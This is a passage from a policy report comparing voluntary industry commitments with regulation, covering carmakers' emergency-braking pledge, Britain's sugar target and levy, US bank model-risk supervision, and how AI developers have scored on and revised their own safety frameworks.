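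The timing also suggests that the deadline drove adoption. General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche all jumped from 75% or less to at least 96% in the last year before it. Customer demand is unlikely to have risen so sharply at all four companies in the same year. Companies moved more slowly on vehicles with a later deadline. In 2023, General Motors had fitted the brakes to just 6% of its trucks between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds.

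### What the braking pledge left out

The manufacturers had pledged only fairly weak automatic braking. A system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. It could therefore qualify even if a car approaching an obstacle at 25 mph still hit it at 15 mph. Slowing the car that much removes almost two thirds of the energy of the crash, which is useful in city traffic. But the pledge required nothing at higher speeds, and NHTSA found that the vast majority of deaths, injuries and property damage occur above 25 mph. Only 16 of the 1,798 fatal rear-end crashes in its 2019 data happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less.

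The pledge also did not require cars to brake for pedestrians. Crashes killed 6,272 pedestrians in 2019, mostly in the dark. Many manufacturers added pedestrian detection anyway, but MITRE found that it reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9%. NHTSA doubted that ratings would spread good pedestrian systems as quickly as they had spread ordinary emergency braking, because pedestrian systems protect people outside the car rather than those in it.

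The pledge may have delayed a stricter rule. Consumer groups petitioned NHTSA for a mandate in January 2016, and the agency refused a year later, partly because it expected the pledge and its own ratings to achieve much the same result. This is the danger in Fleckinger and Glachant's model, in which voluntary action makes a regulator less eager to seek a law. In 2021 Congress ordered the agency to set a minimum standard.

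NHTSA issued the standard in 2024. From September 2029, nearly all new light vehicles would have to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. In the fastest tests, the driver would do some of the braking. The agency estimated that this would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. It expected most vehicles to need only new software and about 5% to need another radar sensor. The total cost would be $354 million a year, or about $24 per vehicle if Americans buy 15 million a year.

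The automakers' trade association sued in January 2025, calling the standard "practically impossible" to meet with available technology, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French translation of a Reuters report. The court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for large manufacturers from 2029 to September 2031. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline still stands in December 2026, although the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests that the change is final.

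The technical evidence is mixed. NHTSA had justified the standard by pointing out that many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided collisions in its tests, even at higher speeds. In 2026 it said that preliminary tests of 2025 models showed difficulties at high speed and in low light. Both findings may be right, since some models can do well while others struggle, but the law requires every new model to pass. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that the agency also feared manufacturers would be unable to certify some vehicles and so could not legally sell them. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the extra two years an "unnecessary delay".

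Outside ratings have kept some pressure on automakers. IIHS introduced a harder test at higher speeds in 2024, and only three of the first ten small SUVs did well. By February 2025, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles had earned one of the top two grades, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025). The later group included different vehicles, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Government ratings have been less dependable, since NHTSA postponed its tougher tests by a year after the industry asked for more time.

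The pledge was faster than the law but much less demanding. NHTSA had expected the pledge to make emergency braking standard three years earlier than a regulation would. The manufacturers met their main target at least six years before any federal requirement takes effect.

### Why carmakers kept their promise

Unlike many safety measures, emergency braking protects the person who pays for it. Avoiding a crash spares the driver injury and repair bills, so a manufacturer can advertise the feature and recover at least part of its cost. Insurers also gain, which gave IIHS's members a reason to support the pledge.

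The commitment was also easy to meet and check. Several companies already sold the technology when they signed, and the deadline was more than six years away, so manufacturers had time to add it when they redesigned a model. Each of the 20 companies had only one number to report, which made them easy to compare. Consumer Reports used the 2020 figures to demand that Fiat Chrysler in particular explain how it would catch up. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) reports that Fiat Chrysler's successor, Stellantis, went from 43% in 2021 to more than 95% a year later.

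Almost full membership also mattered, because with more than 99% of the market covered, no large competitor could undercut the others by leaving out the brakes as long as everyone kept the promise. This is close to competitive equivalence, though no law required it. The same companies went to court when a rule required more than they thought they could deliver. Their record on the pledge therefore shows that they would adopt a cheap feature that customers wanted, but it is little evidence of whether they would voluntarily accept an expensive one.

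### Sugar in British food and drink

In the same years, the British government set a voluntary sugar target for some products and taxed the sugar in others. The results are unusually easy to compare, though they cover only the products' sugar content, not accidents or illness.

British children were eating at least twice the recommended amount of sugar in 2016. In its plan against childhood obesity that year, the government asked the whole food industry, from supermarkets to restaurant chains, to cut the sugar in foods such as biscuits, cereals, yoghurts and chocolate by 20% by 2020. Public Health England, then the government's health agency, published the results for each type of food and for leading brands, so a company that ignored the target risked some bad publicity and perhaps stricter rules later.

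The government announced a levy on soft drinks in March 2016 and introduced it in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers had to pay 18 pence per litre on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml, or 24 pence if the drinks had at least 8 grams. The tax on a 330 ml can of ordinary cola was about 8 pence. The levy required companies to pay but did not require them to change their recipes, and Coca-Cola kept the sugar in its original cola.

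In its 2020 progress report, Public Health England compared products sold in shops in 2019 with those in 2015:

| | Foods under the voluntary target | Drinks under the levy |
|---|---|---|
| Average sugar content | down 3.0% | down 43.7% |
| Total sugar sold in these products | up 2.6% | down 35.4% |

Manufacturers made much of the reduction in sugar before the levy began. The government had first expected to raise about £520 million in the first year, but so many manufacturers cut the sugar in their drinks that it lowered its forecast to £240 million by the time the levy started. They knew the start date, the tax and the exact amount of sugar that would exempt them. The levy worked similarly to the threat in Dawson and Segerson's model, but each company could avoid the tax by reducing the sugar in its own drinks, so it gained nothing by leaving the reductions to others.

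The comparison still exaggerates how much more a tax achieves than a target. Drinks companies can replace sugar with sweetener, but sugar is harder to replace in chocolate and biscuits because it also gives them bulk and texture. Under the voluntary programme, the sugar content of cereals and yoghurts fell by about 13%, while chocolate hardly changed. But even the best results for food fell well short of the 20% target and of what the levy achieved.

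Consumers were also turning away from sugary drinks before the levy. Peter Scarborough and colleagues allowed for this trend in a 2020 study of drinks in British supermarkets. By February 2019, the share of drinks with more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml was about 34 percentage points lower than expected without the levy. They found no similar drop among exempt drinks, which makes a general change in taste an unlikely explanation.

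### Numbers, visibility, cost and threat

The four industries differ in many ways, and the entries below are judgements, not measurements. Electricity and sugar each have two rows because a mandate covered only part of the industry or part of the period.

| Case | Number of firms | Visibility of a breach | Cost of compliance | Strength of the threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | A few dozen | High for peers, low for the public | High, but customers paid | Strong: closure by the regulator, insurance | Large improvement, cause uncertain |
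| Electricity, voluntary standards | Hundreds | Low until a blackout | Moderate, with much of the benefit going to neighbours | Weak | Known dangers persisted |
| Electricity, enforceable standards | Over a thousand | Moderate: audits and self-reports | Moderate, plus paperwork | Strong: large fines | More scrutiny, effect on blackouts uncertain |
| Braking pledge | 20 | High | Low | Moderate: ratings, a possible rule | Target met, at low performance |
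| Sugar target for food | Hundreds | High | High for some foods | Weak | Target missed by a wide margin |
| Sugar levy on drinks | Hundreds | High | Fairly low | Strong: a certain tax | Large reduction |

Having few firms probably helps, since 20 carmakers or a few dozen nuclear operators can watch one another closely. But it was not essential, because the levy worked on hundreds of companies that had no need to cooperate. Public information alone achieved little. Anyone could read how much sugar was in a biscuit, but most manufacturers still missed the target because customers liked the biscuits as they were.

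Programmes seem to need a stronger threat behind them when precautions cost more. Carmakers needed only moderate pressure to fit a cheap feature that buyers valued. Nuclear operators accepted expensive duties, but they had a regulator that could close their plants and customers who could not go elsewhere. Weak pressure was not enough when a precaution was costly and mainly protected other people, as with cutting trees along power lines. Similarly, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme may have reduced accidents that were expensive for its members, but not pollution that mostly harmed others.

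AI developers resemble the nuclear operators in number and in how badly one company's disaster could hurt the rest. But they compete for customers much more directly, and outsiders can't count skipped safety tests the way they can count cars without emergency brakes. Lengthy tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons are also more like the systems that protect pedestrians than like ordinary emergency braking, because most of the people the tests would save are not the developer's customers.

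## How bank supervisors make guidance count

Bank examiners, like nuclear plant inspectors, visit regularly, read internal documents and can demand changes without going to court. They judge a bank partly by non-binding guidance. In the United States, this guidance comes mainly from the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. Since 2011, examiners have had guidance on the mathematical models that banks use, including some AI. This model guidance is probably the closest existing example of supervisory expectations for AI, although the agencies weakened it considerably in 2025 and 2026.

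### One credit model under examination

Suppose a national bank with $50 billion in assets uses a machine-learning model to decide which small businesses get loans. It trained the model on data from years when few businesses failed. The model predicts that 2% of the loans in a $4 billion portfolio will default each year, but the actual rate is 3.5%. If the bank loses 60% of the value of each defaulted loan, it loses $84 million a year instead of the expected $48 million.

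Federal law requires a full bank examination every 12 to 18 months, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Take Steps To Refocus Supervision*. Examiners ask for a list of the bank's models, reports from the staff who tested them, and a record of how the models' predictions compared with results. They may find, for example, that the testers report to the head of lending, who wants to lend more, and that nobody has checked the predictions for two years.

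The examiners' main tool is a written finding called a Matter Requiring Attention (MRA). In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalised a rule on when examiners may issue one. National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* describes three levels of response:

| Response | What examiners must show | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A weakness too minor for an MRA | Nothing |
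| MRA | An imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm, or a breach of banking law | Fix the problem and inform the board |
| Enforcement action for an unsafe or unsound practice | An imprudent practice that has caused material financial harm or is likely to | Obey a formal order |

If the predictions had been accurate, the missing checks would probably have led only to an observation, which the bank could ignore. The extra $36 million in losses gives the examiners a much stronger case for an MRA. They have to judge whether that amount is material, because the agencies set no numerical threshold. It might be immaterial if the bank earns $2 billion a year, but not if it earns $200 million.

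The examiners could also cite a violation of law. US lenders must give a rejected applicant specific reasons, and if the bank cannot get them from its model, it is breaking the law even if it makes money on every loan. That can also justify an MRA, though the agencies do not want examiners to issue one for every technical violation.

An MRA comes with a deadline. The bank might promise to retrain the model and move the testers out of the lending department within six months, and the examiners would then check that it had done so. If the bank fails to act, the agency can issue a formal order and impose fines if the bank violates it.

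Examiners also rate banks from 1 (the best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor overall rating raises a bank's deposit insurance premiums, slows approval of mergers and new branches, and can keep its parent company out of new lines of business. A bank planning an acquisition therefore has a strong reason to fix a credit model that its examiners dislike, even if the guidance is not legally binding.

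Bank supervisors make little use of publicity. Examination reports and supervisory letters are confidential, though Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026) describes proposals that would let banks share them more easily in some circumstances. Customers therefore cannot punish a bank for a bad finding, and outsiders cannot tell whether the examiners were right. The OCC's manual on MRAs was not public until August 2026, according to Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency*.

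### Whether findings change what banks do

Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that 2013 guidance on leveraged lending, meaning loans to companies that already have heavy debts, had little effect at first. Banks cut these loans only after the agencies clarified in late 2014 what they expected, and the most closely supervised banks cut them most. The original guidance had been public for more than a year by then, so the supervisors' insistence, rather than the text alone, seems to have changed the banks' behaviour.

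Closer supervision also seems to make banks safer. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get more of the supervisors' attention, so Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Plosser compared them with similar banks in other districts that were not among the largest there. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and steadier earnings, and they didn't grow more slowly or earn less.

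But banks do not always fix the problems that supervisors find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had responded to a breach of its interest-rate limits by changing the assumptions in its model, which made the risk look smaller. The examiners had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but did not force it to correct them in time.

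### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the first full guidance on model risk in April 2011, after models had badly underestimated losses in the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve's version is known as SR 11-7, and the FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017. Banks were to keep a list of their models, have each one tested by people who had not built it, and review it at least once a year. They were also to ensure "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough independence and authority to get a model changed.

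None of this was law, but supervisors' expectations for model risk "ballooned" over the following decade, according to Mondaq's article on the 2025 changes. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks that it would not require them to validate their models every year. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve's introductory letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), calls SR 26-2.

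The agencies kept many of the principles, including effective challenge, testing and continued monitoring, but made them more flexible. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, how often a bank tests a model depends on the model and its purpose. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before testing is complete if it attends more closely to the model's limits. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models.

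The agencies also wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They had already adopted formal rules to the same effect in 2021, so this statement changed less than it seems to. In a footnote, they kept their power to act when poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. In the example, the examiners could not criticise the bank merely for departing from SR 26-2. They would have to connect the neglected checks to the loan losses or to a breach of law.

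Another footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The bank's credit model is neither, so the guidance still covers it. If the bank instead used a large language model to read business plans and recommend loans, SR 26-2 would not apply. The bank would have to determine suitable controls through its own risk management practices, and its examiners would have no agreed standard for judging them.

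A technical argument for the exclusion is that traditional testing works poorly for systems that can give different answers to the same question, as the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026) explain in a July letter. They also quote the OCC's April statement that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. For now, the most detailed US guidance on bank models does not cover the systems that frontier developers sell.

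### The Treasury's AI framework

Banks can look for more detail in the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the US Treasury released on 19 February 2026. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, wrote it with contributions from more than 100 financial institutions. It adapts a general AI framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* notes that the NIST framework is also voluntary.

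A firm fills in a questionnaire about how much it relies on AI, which places it at one of four stages. The stage determines how many of the 230 control objectives apply. According to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), 21 apply at the first stage and all 230 at the last. One objective is to keep track of the laws and contracts that apply to the firm's AI and build them into its procedures. Each objective comes with five sample controls and four examples of evidence.

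The framework creates no legal duty. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use in the* presents it as a practical tool. KPMG, which helped write the framework, warns that following the examples does not guarantee that a firm will meet regulators' expectations.

Law firms nevertheless predict that examiners will use the framework. ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) calls it "soft law" and expects it to become an important reference in examinations even if no regulator adopts it. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* adds that state regulators look to such guidance to learn what good practice is, even if federal oversight becomes less aggressive. The Cyber Risk Institute clearly hopes regulators will use the framework too. Its *Response to Consultation* describes the framework's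 evidence requirements as suited to financial institutions "and their regulators", and asks an international regulatory body to cite the framework.

These are informed guesses from firms that also sell compliance advice. Later events have made the prediction less likely to come true at the federal level. In March, ZwillGen cited the framework's alignment with SR 11-7, which the agencies withdrew the next month. The August rule steered examiners at the OCC and the FDIC away from findings about policies and documents, the subject of many of the 230 objectives.

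Nobody appears to have published a count of the firms that use the framework. The industry has promoted it, for instance through a webinar that the Investment Company Institute, a trade association for fund managers, announced in *Overview of the CRI Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). But a firm that attends a webinar or helps write the framework may not apply it to, say, a credit model. A count could also overstate use, because a firm at the first stage could claim to follow the framework after meeting fewer than a tenth of its objectives.

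### Rivals without an examiner

The July letter responded to sound practices for AI proposed by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The two associations represent large US banks and foreign banks in the United States. They argued that if supervisors place heavy expectations on banks while non-bank lenders face none, banks will adopt AI more slowly and business will move to less regulated firms. They asked for comparable standards for comparable risks, and added that if AI threatens the whole economy, regulators should cover critical infrastructure in general.

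Business does move this way. In the study of leveraged lending, non-bank lenders took over some of the lending that banks gave up. Greg Buchak and colleagues (2018) found that non-banks' share of new US home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, and attributed about 60% of the growth to heavier regulation of banks. That regulation included capital requirements and cost banks much more than checking a model would, so the figure does not show how many loans AI guidance would drive away.

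The usual reply is that banks also get special privileges. The government insures their deposits, which lets them borrow cheaply, and the Federal Reserve can lend to them in an emergency. Suppose the bank in the example spends $2 million a year testing its credit model, which is 0.05% of its $4 billion in loans. If insured deposits make its funding half a percentage point cheaper than a non-bank's, it saves $20 million a year on the same loans. A non-bank would therefore have higher costs despite its lighter rules.

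A non-bank's failure also usually costs the deposit insurance fund nothing, which is a reason to supervise non-banks less than banks. But the non-banks in the leveraged lending study borrowed more from banks as they expanded, so some of the risk may have returned to the banks. And a faulty model that wrongly rejects an applicant does the same harm whether or not the lender holds insured deposits. The associations therefore have a good case for common rules where the harm is the same, but a weaker case for relaxing the rules that protect depositors.

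### The Basel capital accord

In the 1980s, US regulators wanted banks to hold more capital, which is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer. American banks made a similar complaint, that Japanese rivals with much less capital could lend more cheaply. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from leading economies, agreed that international banks should have capital worth at least 8% of their risk-adjusted assets by the end of 1992. A $100 loan to a company required $8 of capital, while a loan to the government of a rich country required none.

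The accord was not legally binding, but the member countries wrote it into their national rules. Its two stated aims were making the banking system sounder and "diminishing an existing source of competitive inequality among international banks".

Scholars disagree about which aim mattered more. Ethan Kapstein emphasised regulators' shared fear of bank failures after Latin American countries stopped paying their debts in 1982, though he also thought American and British power was important. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that the accord was mainly a way to shift costs onto foreigners. They thought American politicians wanted to satisfy voters angry about helping the banks, and could do so without putting those banks at a disadvantage if Japanese banks had to meet the same standard.

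The negotiations give some support to Oatley and Nabors. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint proposal without the other governments. Foreign banks needed access to New York and London, so those governments had good reason to join. Japan still won a concession that let its banks count part of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. John Wagster found in 1996 that shareholders of Japanese banks gained as the accord took shape, which suggests that it failed to remove the banks' advantage.

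The accord may have improved safety whatever its motive. A 1999 Basel Committee study reported that the average capital ratio of major banks in the member countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. But because every company loan required the same capital per dollar, a bank could also raise its ratio by lending to riskier companies at higher interest and cutting back on safer ones. The common rule made banks easier to compare, but banks with the same ratio could still differ in how safe they were.

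### Procedure, paperwork and judgement

Before a US agency makes a binding rule, it normally has to publish a draft and consider public comments. It can usually issue guidance without doing so. If examiners then treat the guidance as compulsory, the agency has in effect made a rule without those safeguards. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, concluded that the leveraged lending guidance counted as a rule under a law that requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress.

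The 2021 rules and SR 26-2 address this objection by removing much of the guidance's force, which is a loss if the guidance was sensible. An agency could instead put its most important expectations through the full procedure and enforce them, but it would lose some of the speed that makes guidance attractive for a technology that changes every few months.

Banks also complain that guidance turns into box-ticking, and the two associations warn that AI checklists would take staff away from more serious risks. The August rule addresses this by requiring examiners to support a finding with objective facts and, unless a law has been broken, to link it to material financial harm. *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026) notes that this leaves banks with more of the responsibility for smaller risks. The American Bankers Association wanted examiners to go further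 and provide "demonstrable and quantifiable evidence" that harm was likely, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA offers changes to FDIC, OCC proposed safety and soundness rules* (2025).

Such evidence often comes late. In the credit example, the neglected checks were visible two years before anyone could have measured the losses. The new rule's definition of financial harm covers five of the six things that examiners rate but omits management, according to Mondaq's article on the rule. Yet poor management is often the earliest warning. Critics of supervision see a different problem at Silicon Valley Bank, where they think findings about procedures distracted examiners from the interest-rate risk that brought the bank down. Both problems can occur at the same bank, and a stricter test for findings addresses only the distraction.

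Examiners also differ in how strict they are. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) studied US banks that federal and state examiners take turns inspecting, and found that the federal examiners lowered ratings nearly twice as often. The Bank Policy Institute reports that some of its members have met examiners who do not understand the benefits and risks of particular uses of AI. The August rule may make examiners more consistent by defining terms, but they must still decide what is "likely" and "material".

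### AI developers without an examiner

Like SR 11-7, a frontier safety framework describes testing, independent challenge and monitoring in general terms that leave a good deal to judgement. But no AI developer has a standing examiner who can read its internal test results, set a deadline for repairs and hold up its next acquisition if it misses the deadline. An evaluator that the developer hires may find the same weaknesses an examiner would, but usually can't require the developer to fix them.

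Bank supervisors control the charter, deposit insurance and permission to expand that a bank needs. An AI developer in the United States needs no comparable permission to train or sell a model. Hiring examiners for AI would therefore not be enough, and a government would also have to require such permission or find another form of pressure.

The new test for bank findings would also work badly for AI. It concerns harm to the bank and the deposit insurance fund, but most of the harm from misuse of an AI model would fall on people outside the company. Even with a wider definition of harm, examiners could rarely show that a catastrophe was "likely" if the chance in a given year was 2%. They would need authority to act on a serious weakness before it caused any damage.

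Bank supervision reaches AI developers through the banks that buy their products. Under SR 26-2, banks are expected to test the models they buy as well as those they build, although the guidance leaves out generative AI. The two associations say a single bank has little power to demand safeguards or training data from a large AI company. They want regulators to use the Bank Service Company Act, which lets US bank supervisors examine some companies that provide services to banks. An examiner could then inspect part of a developer's business directly, but mainly to protect banks, so the examiner would have little reason to ask whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

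## What AI companies have done with their own commitments

No examiner reads an AI developer's internal test results, so outsiders have to judge whether a company keeps its promises mostly by what it publishes. Several groups have scored the companies this way since 2023. Meanwhile, the companies have rewritten their frameworks, and in the summer of 2026 two of them stopped some of their most important work.

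### Scores for the White House commitments

Sixteen companies signed the White House commitments: seven in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses and whether it pays people who report flaws. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

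The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 conditions (83%), Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Apple four. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The paper's main text also gives this average as 22.9%, but that can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and no company met more than two of the three conditions.

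A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but the company may still have acted. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the signatories never promised to publish proof, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Other scores are probably too high. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

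The scores also can't show what the pledge changed, because Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023 and none for similar companies that never signed. Some of the conduct is older than the pledge. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described how outside experts had attacked the model to test it. All 16 companies report what their models can do, but they might have done so without the pledge because it also advertises the models.

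The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. The first group had two more months to comply, but Wang and colleagues suspect that its business practices already fitted the commitments better. This is the selection problem from the studies of Responsible Care, except that here the more careful companies seem to have joined first. The same problem applies to the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members at the time had the six highest scores but were already the leading developers before the forum existed.

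### What the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study done at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies, assessed companies' promises rather than their conduct. It scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

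A company that matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion would score 54%. At least one developer has already promised each of these practices, so the others can't easily call them impractical, though one company might not be able to manage them all at once. The remaining 46 points are for practices that no company promises in full.

The gap between the best practice and the median was widest for governance:

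| Area | Best practice of any company | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis (how much risk is too much) | 39% | 17% |

Part of the low score for analysis is excusable, since nobody yet has good methods for estimating risks such as a model escaping its developer's control. The low scores for governance are harder to excuse, because AI companies could appoint chief risk officers and internal auditors without any new science, as banks have done for decades. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the 12 frameworks got zero for internal audit.

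The wording leaves companies much freedom. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. A developer that promises to avoid "severe" harm has not said how likely that harm may be. Outsiders could at least dispute a specific limit, such as one chance in 10,000 per year. Many frameworks also say that the company "may consider" a major step such as a pause, or will take it "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to the companies' own staff than to outsiders who want to hold the companies to account.

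A company could double its score by rewriting its framework without running any more tests, and a company with a vague framework may still test carefully. Anthropic's scores of 80% on the White House commitments and 34% here therefore don't contradict each other. The percentages also depend on a demanding standard that SaferAI's own researchers helped write, so comparing companies with each other is more informative than comparing them with 100%.

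### Grades in July 2026

The latest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and the companies' answers to a survey.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
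| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

Eight of these companies also received grades in December 2025. Meta's grade has risen since then, three have stayed the same, and the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen. But the institute has added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and the panel has one new expert, so a small change in a grade may not reflect a change in conduct.

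Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its graders share its concerns. A more sceptical panel might have given quite different marks, since the graders weighted the indicators as they saw fit. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how far they disagreed.

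One of the index's findings depends much less on the graders' opinions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic's case is the best documented, because the company publishes old versions of its safety framework and explains the changes.

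### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it could not provide the safeguards that a model's capabilities called for. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose AI development threatened a catastrophe. A footnote in version 2.0, from October 2024, broadened this exception by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then publicly admit the overall danger and press the US government to act.

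Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares its main terms with those of the earlier versions.

| | Before version 3.0 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses or delays the model | Anthropic may pause but does not promise to |
| If rivals are less careful | The pledge still applies, with a narrow exception | The strictest measures become recommendations to the whole industry |
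| Safeguards it promises regardless of rivals | Those required at each threshold | At least the existing protections against chemical and biological misuse |
| Reporting | Results of tests on particular models | A report on overall risk every three to six months |
| Future work | Safeguards fixed in advance for some thresholds | Public goals that Anthropic can change |

The difference is clearest for a model that could help an expert team make a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recommends that the industry make it unlikely that even well-funded attackers could misuse or steal such a model. Anthropic itself promises only to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on the threat. On 14 May 2025, it had already amended its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers those protections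 must stop. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which the protections applied.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that some of the new recommendations were previously unilateral commitments. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic will no longer pause development if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

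Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stops while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. It also says that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the pledge before it had to choose between a long pause and its place in the market.

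Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave the second reason. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think that Anthropic gave in. But the danger is clear, because the same company runs the test and bears the losses from a pause if the model fails. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that crossing the threshold was becoming harder to rule out, and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like.

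The second argument deserves more attention than the first because it would apply even if every rival had made the same promise. A strict penalty for crossing a threshold can make a company's own tests less reliable. But an outside tester could reduce this problem without removing the penalty, so the argument supports independent testing at least as well as it supports dropping the pledge.

Critics have mostly objected that Anthropic let people rely on the old promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think the company broke its commitments, and that some now doubt that any AI company's safety commitments are worth much. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause whatever happened. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay replied that the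 old text read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have made it conditional on other companies' policies from the start if it meant that. The footnote in version 2.0 weakens this objection somewhat, but few people who heard about the pledge would have known about the footnote.

Anthropic has also tightened some parts of the policy. An amendment in April gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, the power to approve the outsiders who review the risk reports. Another clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, is the ninth version in less than three years.

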